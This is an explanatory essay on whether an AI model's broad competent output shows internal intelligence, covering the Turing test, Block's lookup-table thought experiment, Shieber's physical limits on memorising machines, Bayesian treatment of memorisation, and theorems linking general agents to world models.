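# Does competent output across a widening range of inputs show that an AI model is intelligent inside?

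## What the question asks

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since 1950 about whether a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent. That year, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the more precise question of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. For decades the machines in this argument were mostly imaginary, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now pass Turing's test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also pass many other tests that psychologists associate with sophisticated thinking in humans.

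In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes some people who conclude that models show signs of thinking because they passed the test, some who accept that models passed but deny that they are intelligent, and some who dispute that any model has passed.

In the debate about machines, intelligence means "the possession of thought or reason", as the philosopher Ned Block puts it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). This sense is more basic than the one a teacher uses when calling one pupil more intelligent than another, which compares two people who both think. Whether a system is conscious is a separate question that requires different evidence. One can ask whether a system reasons about a chess position without asking whether it feels anything while doing so.

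### The inference and its three readings

The argument from output to intelligence usually runs like this:

1. On the inputs that people have tried, the model answers well.
2. The range of inputs that it handles keeps growing.
3. The people who judge the answers find them sensible or correct.
4. Therefore the structure inside the model is intelligent.

The argument draws a conclusion about internal structure, meaning what happens in a system between input and output, from premises about answers and the people who read them. Something has to connect the premises to the conclusion, and most of the disagreement is about what that is.

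Inferring intelligence from competent performance is so familiar with people that we hardly notice doing it. Mercier (2026) reports that experiment participants accurately predicted how another person would do at arithmetic, and that people routinely judge competence from cues such as past accuracy and the difficulty of the task. But they know they are judging a human being, as Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University, pointed out on the Santa Fe Institute podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 5*. A university that admits a student on an exam score can infer a good deal about what else the student can do because it knows a human earned the score. It lacks that background when a computer program earns the same score.

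People who extend the inference to machines tend to rely on the breadth of the machines' competence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* contrasts early AI systems, each focused on a single task, with current models, which it argues already have the key property of generality.

People who argue this way may have any of three claims in mind. One, the meaning claim, is that wide competence is simply what "intelligent" means. This makes intelligence like fluency in a language, a comparison Shieber (2007) draws in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Someone who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency, because speaking like that is what fluency is. But a boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because a cold has a hidden cause and the symptoms can occur without it.

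The weaker, evidence claim is that wide competence makes a system more likely to be intelligent, as coughing makes a cold more likely. Turing seems closer to this view than to a definition. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as saying in a 1952 radio broadcast that if he had to define thinking, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

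The structure claim is that wide competence is evidence of one particular kind of internal organisation. A popular candidate is a world model, which is information in a system that can be used to predict how its environment changes, including in response to actions. O'Reilly's *In search of a model for modeling intelligence* hypothesises that all intelligence derives from such a model, and that the most successful systems will have "runnable" ones, which can simulate an action without taking it.

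Different findings would refute each of these claims. The meaning claim is false if we can imagine even one machine that answers everything sensibly without being intelligent, whether or not anyone could build it. Block proposed his lookup-table machine, which finds each reply in a stored list and works nothing out, as such a counterexample. The evidence claim can still be true, because an alternative explanation that relies on an impossible machine does little to weaken the evidence. The structure claim can be false even when the evidence claim is true. Block imagines engineers who want a machine to draw inferences from English sentences. They could write rules that operate on the English directly, or they could have the machine translate each sentence into a logical language and use simpler rules there. An observer could be certain that the finished machine reasons and still not know which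 design the engineers chose.

### Behaviourism, psychologism and functionalism

Behaviourism about intelligence holds that being intelligent is just having the right dispositions or capacities to respond. It accepts the meaning claim and descends from logical behaviourism, which treated every statement about the mind as equivalent in meaning to a statement about behaviour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). On that view, "Henry has a toothache" means roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw.

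Few philosophers now accept that account of toothache, because a good actor can moan without being in pain and a stoic can stay silent through real pain. Block, who rejects behaviourism, points out that the objection about actors doesn't carry over to intelligence, since anything that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to need intelligence to do it. This is probably the strongest point in behaviourism's favour.

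Stoics and paralysed people are still a problem for the behaviourist, because they can be intelligent without showing it. Block answers this objection for the behaviourist by defining intelligence as a capacity rather than a disposition. To a first approximation, a disposition is a list of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, the system emits output *o*". A capacity adds an internal condition, as in "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, it emits *o*". A paralysed person lacks the disposition to answer but still has the capacity. The strongest behaviourist definition therefore identifies conversational intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody happens to make.

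Block uses "psychologism" for the opposing view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet only one be intelligent. This contradicts the meaning claim but not the evidence claim. Psychologism also sounds like prejudice in favour of human brains. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that a robot that behaved as a language speaker does would deserve the same credit as a human, however different its mechanism. Block partly agrees, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians stupid because they turned out to think by quite different mechanisms. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing does not count as intelligent. It does not require all intelligent systems to use the same kind, so it gives the structure claim very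 little support.

Functionalism holds that a state counts as a thought or a desire because of its role, which consists of what causes it, what other mental states it leads to, and what behaviour results. The material doesn't matter, so silicon can play the role as well as neurons can. An early version describes a mind with a table of instructions, each of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I, it goes into state S2 and produces output O". The inclusion of internal states distinguishes functionalism from behaviourism. Two machines can pair the same inputs with the same outputs while passing through different states, and a functionalist can say that only one of them thinks. (Some functionalists have argued that inner differences with no effect on actual or potential behaviour are irrelevant to intelligence, and Block wrote partly to rebut that argument.) A functionalist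 can therefore reject the meaning claim, accept the evidence claim, and accept a mild form of the structure claim, on which good output is evidence of states that stand in the right causal relations, whatever those states are made of.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive science normally uses the terms "performance" and "competence" to distinguish output from what lies behind it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In their example, a student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent.

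So neither a good score nor a bad one proves whether a model has an ability. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost exclusively to question good scores. They cite experiments by Hu and Frank on grammar. A model asked which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", may choose badly. The results were often better when the experimenters instead compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. Answering questions about grammar takes an extra skill, and the lack of that skill had hidden the models' grammatical ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people with machines should equalise such constraints before anyone draws a conclusion.

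Competence in this sense also depends on why a system succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a model relying on a table of memorised sums is competent at addition, because the table doesn't contain the answer to a new sum. They do count a model as competent if it has learned a general procedure for adding, even one that no human uses.

### Output as evidence

How much should a run of good answers raise anyone's confidence? Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the form of an answer:

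odds after the output = odds before × (probability of the output if the system is intelligent ÷ probability of the output if it is not)

How strongly a model's output indicates intelligence depends on how much more likely an intelligent system is to produce it than an unintelligent one. Even impressive output is not evidence of intelligence if both are equally likely to produce it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects breadth as evidence. Suppose that an intelligent system answers any exam question correctly 90% of the time, and that the only unintelligent alternative is a memoriser that has stored the answers to published questions. The memoriser also scores 90% on published questions, but it guesses on new ones and gets 30% of them right. Before the exam, an observer thinks there is a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain model is intelligent.

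Correct answers across more subjects raise the probability only if they include questions the rival would be less likely to answer correctly. The model now gets a hundred published questions right, drawn from forty subjects. The rival would do equally well on these, so each answer multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the probability stays at 20%. Then the model gets four new questions right. Each multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, and all four together multiply them by 81. The odds become 81 to 4, a probability of about 95%.

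That calculation assumed that the memoriser's four guesses were independent. But one trick may solve all four questions, even if they look different to an examiner. Suppose the memoriser has a 30% chance of having that trick and fails without it. The probability of four right answers is then 0.9 to the fourth power, about 0.66, for the intelligent system and 0.3 for the memoriser. The odds that the system is intelligent little more than double, and the probability reaches only about 35%.

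Pavlick's examples of such tricks come from multiple-choice exams. "All of the above" is right more often than not when it appears, and answers that contain "always" or "never" are usually wrong. None of these tricks always works, but Pavlick thinks a program that combined enough of them could get close to a perfect score.

Wrong answers are also evidence. In the invented example, an intelligent system misses a new question 10% of the time and the memoriser misses it 70% of the time, so one miss divides the odds that a system is intelligent by seven. If an awkward format would make even an able system miss half the time, a miss lowers those odds by less than a third. The panicking student's wrong answers are weak evidence for the same reason.

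Repeated testing is enough to rule out some rival explanations, such as luck. Shieber mentions a machine that types at random and might, by astronomical luck, hold one sensible conversation. More and longer tests make that explanation arbitrarily improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* therefore gives more weight to success over many long sessions with varied and skilled questioners than to success in a single short one. But a machine that has memorised its answers can pass any number of sessions if the questions stay within what it has stored.

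How a system was made also bears on whether its behaviour shows intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, calls the step from behaviour to intelligence an inference to the best explanation, which should use all the available information. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not after learning that many people have been making things that look like apples. Maudlin would infer intelligence from the competent output of a person, or even of an alien that had evolved, but he thinks the fact that engineers built language models to produce such output is a reason not to infer it for them. The principle seems right, but he also says that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being impossibly large. This assumes that language models are unintelligent,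 which is the point in dispute.

### How a language model is made

How developers produce a language model determines which unintelligent processes could explain its competent output. A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps to build an answer.

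The function contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, so they contain whatever the model retains from training. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes from an input to produce its output, and they change with every input.

Training begins with pretraining on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Later stages start from this pretrained model. For models trained to reason at length, Millière and Rathkopf describe further training on selected examples of step-by-step reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems, and the weights shift towards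 outputs that were rewarded. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and can fail a problem that they would solve if allowed more steps.

All of this training adjusts the weights according to the model's outputs. People wrote the program that trains the model, as Pavlick points out, but nobody chooses the individual weights, and many different settings could have satisfied the training objective. A stored answer and a general procedure can both make the right token more probable. The training text includes a vast number of questions with their answers, so memorisation, as in the invented example, is a serious alternative explanation, at least for correct answers to familiar questions.

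The question also depends on which system is meant. Developers often wrap a model in ordinary code, called a harness, that lets it keep notes, run programs and search the web. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that the model and harness together may have a capacity that the model alone lacks.

Evidence on this question can be behavioural, representational or mechanistic. In a standard psychological test, a boy named Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is out, and the model is asked where he will look for it. A correct answer is behavioural evidence, but the model could have memorised it. Representational evidence comes from checking whether the model's activations contain a pattern that stands for where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separate from where it really is. Such a pattern shows that the information is present, though the model may not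 use it. For mechanistic evidence, researchers change the pattern so that it stands for green instead of blue, and see whether the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. This requires access to the model's weights, which confines most such research to small models and narrow tasks.

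## Thought experiments: a machine that answers from a stored table

A model's answers alone don't show whether it memorised them. In a 1981 thought experiment, Block took memorisation to its limit by imagining a machine with a stored reply to everything anyone could say to it. If such a machine could exist without being intelligent, intelligence isn't just the ability to respond well.

### The definition under attack

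Block wanted to refute the strongest version of behaviourism, so he first fixed a flaw in a simpler version. Under the simplest definition based on Turing's test, a system is intelligent if it passes the test when someone gives it. That makes the test infallible, so nobody could ask whether a machine had passed by luck or failed for an irrelevant reason. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass removes this problem, because a single result is then only evidence of the disposition.

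Block next removed the human judge, since whether a machine thinks shouldn't depend on how gullible its questioners are. He doubted that anyone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, but he granted the behaviourist that assumption. Finally, he replaced the disposition to respond sensibly with the capacity to do so, to allow for people who are paralysed or unwilling to answer. He calls the resulting view, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence.

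### How the machine works

A typist can produce only so much text in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of characters, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and record the list on tape. To keep that party's replies consistent, they write them all as one person with one history, and Block uses his Aunt Bertha as the example.

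The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) gives an example conversation in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The questioner types "It's so sunny today". The machine finds all the conversations on its tape that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, which might be "Gee, the forecast was for rain." If the questioner then types "Yes, I lied", the machine narrows its search to conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one at random and prints the fourth. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

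This is the string-searching version. Block also describes a tree-searching version, which saves space by storing each shared opening of a conversation only once. The programmers write one reply to each possible first remark. Below each reply, they add a branch for everything the questioner might say next, write one reply for each branch, and so on. The machine only has to keep track of its place in the tree.

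To be convincing, the machine would need to store, with each reply, a list of times at which to print its characters. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so people could tell the machine from her if it printed both answers at the same speed.

The idea extends beyond conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures in black and white dots. Only a finite number of such pictures can occur in a finite time. If an intelligent creature could have senses like these, programmers could in principle list every sequence of sensations it might receive and store a suitable movement for each. A robot with that table would act sensibly in every situation it could meet.

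The basic idea is older than Block's paper. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces it to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who observed in 1956 that a machine with a complete set of stored responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense.

### Why it doesn't count as intelligent

Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. But Block thinks that if engineers built general methods of learning and problem solving into a machine, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents who raised it.

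Block thinks the lookup-table machine satisfies the behaviourist's definition and a two-way radio doesn't. One might object that the table, like the radio, is only a channel for other people's intelligence and so lacks the capacity to reply sensibly. But a radio produces sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so nobody hears the questions put to it, and the capacity to reply is in the machine itself.

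A behaviourist could also object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block replies with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so each of them sees brilliant chess from Jones. Anyone who learns how he does it will stop taking the games as evidence that he is clever. Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

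Block considers the machine unintelligent because it does so little with the information it has, not strictly because it copies. He adds in a note that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, although it would echo nobody. The machine lacks what he calls "richness" of processing. He admits that he can't say exactly what richness is, but suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He compares his position to that of someone faced with a definition of life on which paper clips are alive, who can reject the definition without having a better one. That is fair, but his argument then relies on our being as sure that the table is unintelligent as we are that paper clips aren't alive.

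This also explains why the argument doesn't count against Block's Martians, who write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Their minds work differently from ours, but they process the information they receive extensively, whereas the table barely processes it at all.

John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, resembles Block's argument but has a much broader target. Searle imagines himself in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his conclusion that going through the steps of a program that simulates a Chinese speaker wouldn't make him understand Chinese. The rules could be those of any program, so if Searle is right, no program understands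 anything just by running. Block's argument rules out only one kind of program, and he says that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. For someone who accepts Searle's argument, finding sophisticated computations inside a language model would be no better evidence of understanding than its answers are.

### Does the machine really behave like a person?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On his account, the example supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be "chaos inside".

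This works only if an intelligent speaker would say something that the machine wouldn't. Block's list of objections includes two possible differences. A machine whose tape is a year old has no information about recent events, and any such machine runs out of things to say at the end of its longest stored conversation. Block answers the first by saying that Robinson Crusoe was intelligent without knowing the news. This seems right, and the machine could even discuss the news if the questioner told it what had happened, because the tape includes conversations in which questioners do that.

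A bigger problem is that the tape runs out. Block replies that people also stop talking eventually, because they die. But a person given another year of life could keep talking without anyone writing her lines. Block accepts that people may have an unlimited capacity to converse in some idealised sense. He argues that a behaviourist can't appeal to it, because describing the idealisation means describing a person's language mechanisms, memory and motives, which are internal. He also imagines programmers who keep adding to the tape during the conversation without ever hearing the questions. That machine need never fall silent, so a behaviourist can't use silence to prove that it is unintelligent.

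### Could the table be intelligent after all?

McDermott disputes that the table is stupid. He thinks people reach this conclusion by imagining a clerk who looks up answers, then asking what the clerk understands. But the clerk represents only one part of the machine. People don't remember signals passing between parts of their brains, and we don't consider them stupid because of it. He thinks we should compare a person with the whole table.

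His main argument begins with an imaginary program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to be intelligent. (Those who think no program could be intelligent don't need Block's table to make their case.) The program has a store of beliefs. Each time it receives a remark it works out a reply from the remark and the beliefs, prints the reply and updates the beliefs. A compiler, which is a program that rewrites other programs, could turn this into a table as follows:

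1. It makes a separate branch of the program for every remark that the judge could type.
2. Within a branch, the remark and the beliefs are both known. The compiler can therefore work out the reply and the new beliefs in advance, and replace all the reasoning in that branch with an instruction to print the reply.
3. It does the same for the judge's next remark within every branch, and continues until each branch has used up the hour.

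The finished program is a lookup table, a vast list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these remarks, print this". It contains no beliefs and does no reasoning. None of the steps that produced it changed the program's behaviour, and ordinary compilers routinely make small changes of the same sort. McDermott can find no step at which the program plausibly stops being intelligent, so he concludes that nobody can dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too.

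This argument is ingenious, but it looks like the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, yet someone who keeps removing grains will eventually have no heap left.

Step 2 also has a problem. To fill in the replies, the compiler has to carry out Aunt Bertha's reasoning for every remark in every possible conversation. If the original program thinks when it runs, the thinking seems to have happened during compilation, and the table records the results. McDermott himself rejects tables made by actors who improvise every conversation in advance. He asks us to imagine actors who stay one remark ahead of the judge, then two, then three, until they have recorded everything beforehand. He can't find a length of delay at which the judge stops talking to the actors. The same reasoning seems to apply to a table compiled from a thinking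 program.

Block's verdict still seems more plausible, although it is an intuition about a machine nobody can picture properly. If it is correct, intelligence cannot be defined purely in terms of responses.

### How big the table would be

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block gives the numbers himself. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them mean something, and that an hour-long test would take about 100 sentences. Any of the 10^15 sentences could come at each of the 100 turns, which gives

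(10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings.

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree needs new branches only for the questioner's remarks, but if the questioner types 50 of the 100 sentences, it still has 10^750 paths.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If the machine breaks a law of nature, it will be a law of physics about how much information fits into a space, so one can still describe a world in which the machine exists and human psychology is unchanged. He also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe. The tapes could then fit into a space the size of a human head, perhaps recorded by electron-sized creatures.

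He also wonders whether a smaller machine would be enough. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words. Real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could do the same. It might combine a modest number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like the one in ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words.

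McDermott thinks this badly underestimates the problem. He limits the judge to 500 characters per remark, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and gets about 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. Fifty exchanges then give 10^18,350 positions in the tree. (He prints 10^17,500, which doesn't match his figures but doesn't affect the argument.) Tricks that save a few billion billion entries don't noticeably reduce numbers this large.

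To illustrate a useful trick, McDermott imagines a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep", and promises to ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge could have given. A programmer would save the name in one memory location and use a single set of branches for all of them. This makes the machine much smaller, but the machine now keeps track of who it is talking to. He argues that shrinking it to a practical size would mean working out how to handle grammar, meaning and changes of topic, which AI researchers were already trying to do.

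### Testing for memorisation by sampling

Block's appeal to logical possibility is much less help to someone who doubts that a real machine is intelligent, because a real machine has to fit in the universe. Shieber accepts that a lookup table could in principle pass the test, so passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He asks how sure a judge could be that a physical machine isn't a lookup table.

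He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another of a claim by repeatedly answering random challenges that they would eventually fail if the claim were false. Suppose Peter says that two huge networks of dots and lines are different, not the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles it, and asks Peter which one it came from. He can work it out every time if the networks are different, but he can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right in all *k* rounds is 1 in 2^*k*, which is about one in a million after twenty rounds. Victoria still doesn't have a proof in the ordinary sense, but she can make her remaining doubt as small as she likes by adding rounds.

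Shieber compares the Turing test to throwing darts at random at a partly red board, and uses the analogy to infer a general capacity from a sample of conversations. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red area, red is very unlikely to cover less than half of the board. For a machine, the board is the set of all possible sequences of remarks, and the red area is the set of sequences to which it would respond sensibly.

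Say that a machine has a general capacity if it would handle more than half of all possible sequences, including those that nobody tries. The judge draws *k* sequences at random and accepts the machine if it handles more than three quarters of them. The danger is that a machine without the capacity gets lucky with the draw. Shieber shows that the probability of this is less than

e^(−*ck*), where *c* = (*s* − *l*)² ÷ 2(1 − *l*).

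Here *l* is the share of all sequences that counts as a general capacity, and *s* is the share of the sample that the machine must get right. With *l* = 1/2 and *s* = 3/4, *c* is 1/16. After a hundred conversations, the chance of error is at most 0.2%.

For 300 conversations, Shieber gives an error of about 1 in 10^10 and says he would expect no false positives from testing as many people as there are on Earth. But the bound, e^(−300/16), is about 7 in a billion, which is some seventy times larger. With eight billion candidates, it would allow more than fifty false positives. Reaching 1 in 10^10 takes 369 conversations.

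The slip doesn't weaken his argument, because the bound is very conservative. A machine that handles exactly half of all sequences is like a fair coin, and the chance of at least 225 heads in 300 tosses is less than 1 in 10^18.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes random draws from all possible conversations, and human judges don't choose their questions that way. They may do better than random sampling if they use earlier answers to look for weak points, but they may also do much worse. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine handles well. A reader of the transcript can't tell it from an honest test.

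Running two tests at once can also invalidate them. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes each judge's remarks to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves. Both judges have a sensible conversation but learn nothing about the program.

### The limit set by the universe

To pass a particular set of tests, a memoriser needs to store only the conversations in those tests. But if the tests show that it could handle half of all possible conversations, its table must cover that half. There are about 2^*n* different conversations that contain *n* bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a table that covers half of them has about 2^(*n*−1) entries. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the table's size, so even a huge increase in storage allows only slightly longer conversations.

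Shieber then asks how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. Physicists don't expect to be able to store information in regions smaller than about 10^−35 metres across. If every region of that size held one bit, the observable universe would hold about 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200 to be safe. A table of that size could cover conversations of about 670 bits. English text contains about one bit per character, or five per word, so this is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Block's own figures imply that a list of every possible run of fourteen meaningful sentences would have 10^210 entries, which also exceeds Shieber's limit.

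Errors about physics have little effect on the estimate. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise to only about 800 words, or four minutes of talk. Shieber answers Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter with the holographic principle, a result from research on gravity and quantum theory. According to this principle, the information in a region can't exceed a limit set by its surface area, however finely its matter divides. This brings the capacity of the universe down to about 10^120 bits.

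A table as big as the universe would also be useless in practice, because fetching an answer could take billions of years. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, allowed for this by requiring that a signal from the edge of the machine can reach its centre during the test. The age of the universe then no longer affects the result. His calculations, which assume 200 words a minute, give these limits:

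| Assumptions about the machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, one bit in each smallest region | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| One bit in each smallest region, small enough for signals to arrive in time | 27.1 seconds |
| As large as the universe, with storage limited by surface area | 24.5 seconds |
| Storage limited by surface area, small enough for signals to arrive in time | about 18 seconds |
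| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber puts the limit at "a few seconds", which he considers too short to count as a Turing test. That figure fits only the last row, but half a minute is also too short to be much of a test.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. On Shieber's figures, a table of that size could cover every possible conversation of about nine words. If the model responds sensibly to most long prompts drawn at random from all those that people could write, it can't be using a complete table.

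A machine with limited storage may still have memorised the answers to a very large number of common questions. Limited storage restricts memorisation only when the questions are hard to predict.

### What else could produce the answers

Shieber suggests replacing the definition that Block refuted. He proposes that an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. His tests give very strong evidence that a physical machine meets this condition. He says he has answered only Block's argument, and that some other argument might show that passing the test isn't enough.

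Block had already considered a similar proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It would count sensible responses as intelligent only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that this gives up behaviourism, because it places a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks it is ambiguous. A version of his own machine might qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough to hold a conversation, but human beings might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether. Shieber's physical limit largely removes the worry about postponement, at least for pure tables.

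The objection about the table's size doesn't defeat Block's other example, a computer that starts with the position, speed and charge of every particle in your body. When someone asks you a question, the computer calculates how light from the screen would affect those particles and how your fingers would move as a result. It then types what you would have typed. Block says that when you do philosophy, the machine is only computing the paths of particles. This machine may also be physically impossible, but it doesn't need a table that grows with the length of the conversation. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so the apparatus that simulates an hour could also simulate a decade.

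More practical versions would simulate your neurons, or use a future theory of psychology to work out what you would say. To make this kind of machine seem unintelligent, Block replaces the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing how your mind works. When someone asks who your favourite philosopher is, the tiny person deduces that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and triggers the robot's voice, without understanding the question or the answer.

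These cases are much less convincing than the table. A detailed simulation of your psychology contains states that affect one another much as your thoughts do, and on a functionalist view that may be enough for thinking. Block said only that such machines were "arguably" unintelligent. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that the claim went too far, even if the hedges made it literally true.

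Ruling out the table raises the probability that a system is intelligent, but how much depends on the other possible explanations. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine is intelligent, a 40% chance that it is a complete lookup table, and a 40% chance that it uses some compact method that doesn't amount to intelligence. The machine then passes a long test with unpredictable questions, which the compact method would pass as easily as an intelligent machine would. This result rules out the table and raises the probability that the machine is intelligent from 20% to 33%.

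That compact method could be anything that lets a machine use the same stored information for many inputs. McDermott's program does this when it saves the judge's name in one memory location, and so does a program that simulates every neuron in Aunt Bertha's head. If the judge asks, "What's my name?", both will print "Pradeep".

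## Theorems: what success at many goals implies about an agent's insides

A world model is stored information that lets an agent predict what its actions will do. The agent can use those predictions to pursue any goal, so the same model can serve many inputs. Some researchers have tried to prove that every sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model.

The idea goes back to the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that a "model" in that sense could predict nothing, because it could be a rule that assigns the same action to every situation.

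Richens and colleagues intend their own theorem to be stronger. They are responding to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world. They conclude that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

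### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, such as the possible positions of a robot and the objects around it. The agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions available. Each action leads to the next state with probabilities that never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake traps it permanently. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, which anyone could use to simulate the environment.

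The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal is a sequence of simple ones, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

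The theorem treats the agent as a policy, a rule that gives its action for every goal and every history of events. The agent may make mistakes, up to a limit called the failure rate, δ. With a failure rate of 10%, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, this one must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

The agent has to meet this standard on every goal up to some depth *n*. Richens and colleagues then give a procedure that estimates each probability in the environment just by asking what the policy would do. If the true probability is *p*, the estimate satisfies

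error ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If an outcome has a probability of 50%, the agent's failure rate is 10% and its goals have a depth of up to 101, the error is at most about 0.075. Reducing that limit to 0.0075 requires a hundred times the depth. The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the error can be nearly five times that probability, so an agent can be competent by this standard without having learned that an action occasionally causes a disaster.

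### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

Suppose that a robot can pull a lever that opens a door 70% of the time, and can also press a left or a right button. An experimenter tells it to achieve either of two goals:

- press the left button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open at most *k* times
- press the right button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open more than *k* times.

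The robot can't influence how often the lever works, so the best it can do is pick the likelier goal. The experimenter asks again for each value of *k*:

| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at 7, which gives an estimate of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. A switch at 7 means the agent acts on a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls instead of ten, that range narrows to about one percentage point. The agent doesn't have to pull the lever, because the first button it presses commits it to one of the goals.

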